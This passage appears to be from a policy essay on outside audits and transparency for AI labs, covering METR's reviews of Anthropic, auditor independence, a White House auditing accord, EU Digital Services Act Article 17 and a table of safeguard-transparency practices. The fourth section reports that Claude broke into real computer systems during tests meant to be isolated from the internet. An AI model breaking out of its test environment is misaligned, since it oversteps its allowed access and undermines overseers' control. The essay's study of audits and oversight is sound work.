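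METR had more access for two reviews it published on 5 November. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. But Anthropic would also want to redact the details of a safeguard against rival developers, to avoid helping those developers.

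Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no power that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges points out that such ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a firm.

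METR has nonetheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. This makes it less likely that METR simply approves whatever it reads. But it doesn't answer Gyges's point about power, because Anthropic decides how long METR stays, while a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor over an unwelcome finding.

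Outside review can also lead a company to recheck its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic had found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering files to send to METR, it noticed that its search had missed some transcripts and discovered the fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

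A lab can be wrong about its safeguards without lying. A blog post for security professionals, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. During those months, Anthropic could have sincerely told anyone who asked that the safeguard was fully working, and been wrong. An auditor therefore needs to test the system as well as interview the people who run it.

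Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that task force officials later met the six companies. Each company has to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company that misses the December deadline faces no penalty.

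In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless audit firms can't undercut careful ones. The auditor's own firm would benefit from such rules, but the concern is reasonable because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has some reason to prefer a lenient one.

METR's reviews and the accord are about safety, and a lab could pass a safety audit while quietly giving its competitors worse answers. An audit could settle the dispute with developers only if the lab asked the auditor to check what it tells customers about changes to their answers. The auditor could then publish one sentence on whether the servers changed answers in any other way during a stated period. Nothing METR or the six companies have published so far does this.

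### Europe's rule for platforms

Social media companies and other hosting services in the European Union must give users a "clear and specific" reason when they remove or demote a user's content, or suspend an account, because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. This requirement comes from Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online services since February 2024. The service has to state the facts it relied on, the law or contract term, whether it used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision. The law's introductory text mentions shadowbanning as a restriction of visibility.

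Courts can enforce the rule. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against X, formerly Twitter, for restricting the reach of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, without an adequate explanation. Mekić had found out about the restriction from other people.

Article 17 fits AI models badly. It protects information that a user provides and a service stores, such as a post or a video, but a weakened answer comes from the lab's own model. The photo company's engineer would therefore probably have no right to a reason under it. A customer might have a claim if a lab suspends an account that holds their stored files or published chatbots, but that would depend on whether the law treats the lab's product as a hosting service.

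Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models to give developers who build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. This could arguably include limits added during training and a standing policy of weakening certain answers. But the requirement covers the model in general, so a lab could meet it without telling anyone that a safeguard had acted on a particular request. It also allows labs to protect trade secrets.

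If lawmakers wanted to extend Article 17 to AI models, they could reuse its exception for deceptive commercial content spread in bulk. Services don't have to explain their decisions to the people who spread it, because spammers would learn from the explanations. Distillation through thousands of fake accounts raises a similar problem. A lab could be required to give reasons to ordinary customers but not to a network of fake accounts, though it would need good evidence before treating a busy developer as part of one. The engineer would then be entitled to most of what Anthropic already gives her voluntarily, plus the facts behind the flag and a way to challenge it.

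### Which practices answer which doubts

The table compares the practices with the doubts developers have raised. Entries marked † are inferences, mostly because researchers have tested notices and explanations on social media users, students and other groups, but not on developers who suspect a safeguard.

| Practice | Doubt it answers | What it tells an attacker | Evidence that it helps | Who does it |
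|---|---|---|---|---|
| A notice and category code for each flagged request | Did a safeguard act, and on what subject? | That this attempt failed | Moderate: many Reddit users never noticed a removal without a notice; its value to developers† | Anthropic; OpenAI in some products; Google for general content filters |
| The name of the model that answered | Did I get the model I chose? | That the request fell back | Limited: confidence scores helped people judge single answers; the same effect for model names† | Anthropic; OpenAI in Codex |
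| An announcement of training-time limits, by subject | Is the model weak here on purpose? | Almost nothing† | Weak: it lets developers choose another model† | Anthropic for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| The share of flags that are wrong, by subject | How often does the safeguard stop harmless work? | Very little† | Untested† | None of the three for work on language models |
| A reply to each complaint about a block | Was my request flagged by mistake? | Possibly where the boundary lies† | Mixed: appeals didn't make moderation seem fairer; their effect on errors is unmeasured | Anthropic and OpenAI for account restrictions; Anthropic only collects feedback on single blocks |
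| Vetted access | Can I get legitimate work done? | Little, unless the attacker passes the vetting† | Untested; likely to help those who qualify† | Anthropic and OpenAI for security and biology |
| Incident reports with dates and causes | Was the decline real, and what caused it? | Details of faults that the lab has usually fixed† | Moderate: Anthropic's reports confirmed declines that users had noticed, but some users still doubted the motive | Anthropic; OpenAI in some release notes |
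| An outside audit of what the lab tells customers | Is the lab changing answers in secret? | Nothing, if the auditor publishes only a conclusion† | Weak: preparing files for METR led Anthropic to an incident it had missed; the effect on developers' trust† | Nobody yet; METR reviews Anthropic's safety claims |
| Cryptographic proof of which model answered | Did the promised model write this? | Nothing about how the classifiers work† | The prototype works at high cost; its effect on trust is untested | Anthropic, as a prototype |
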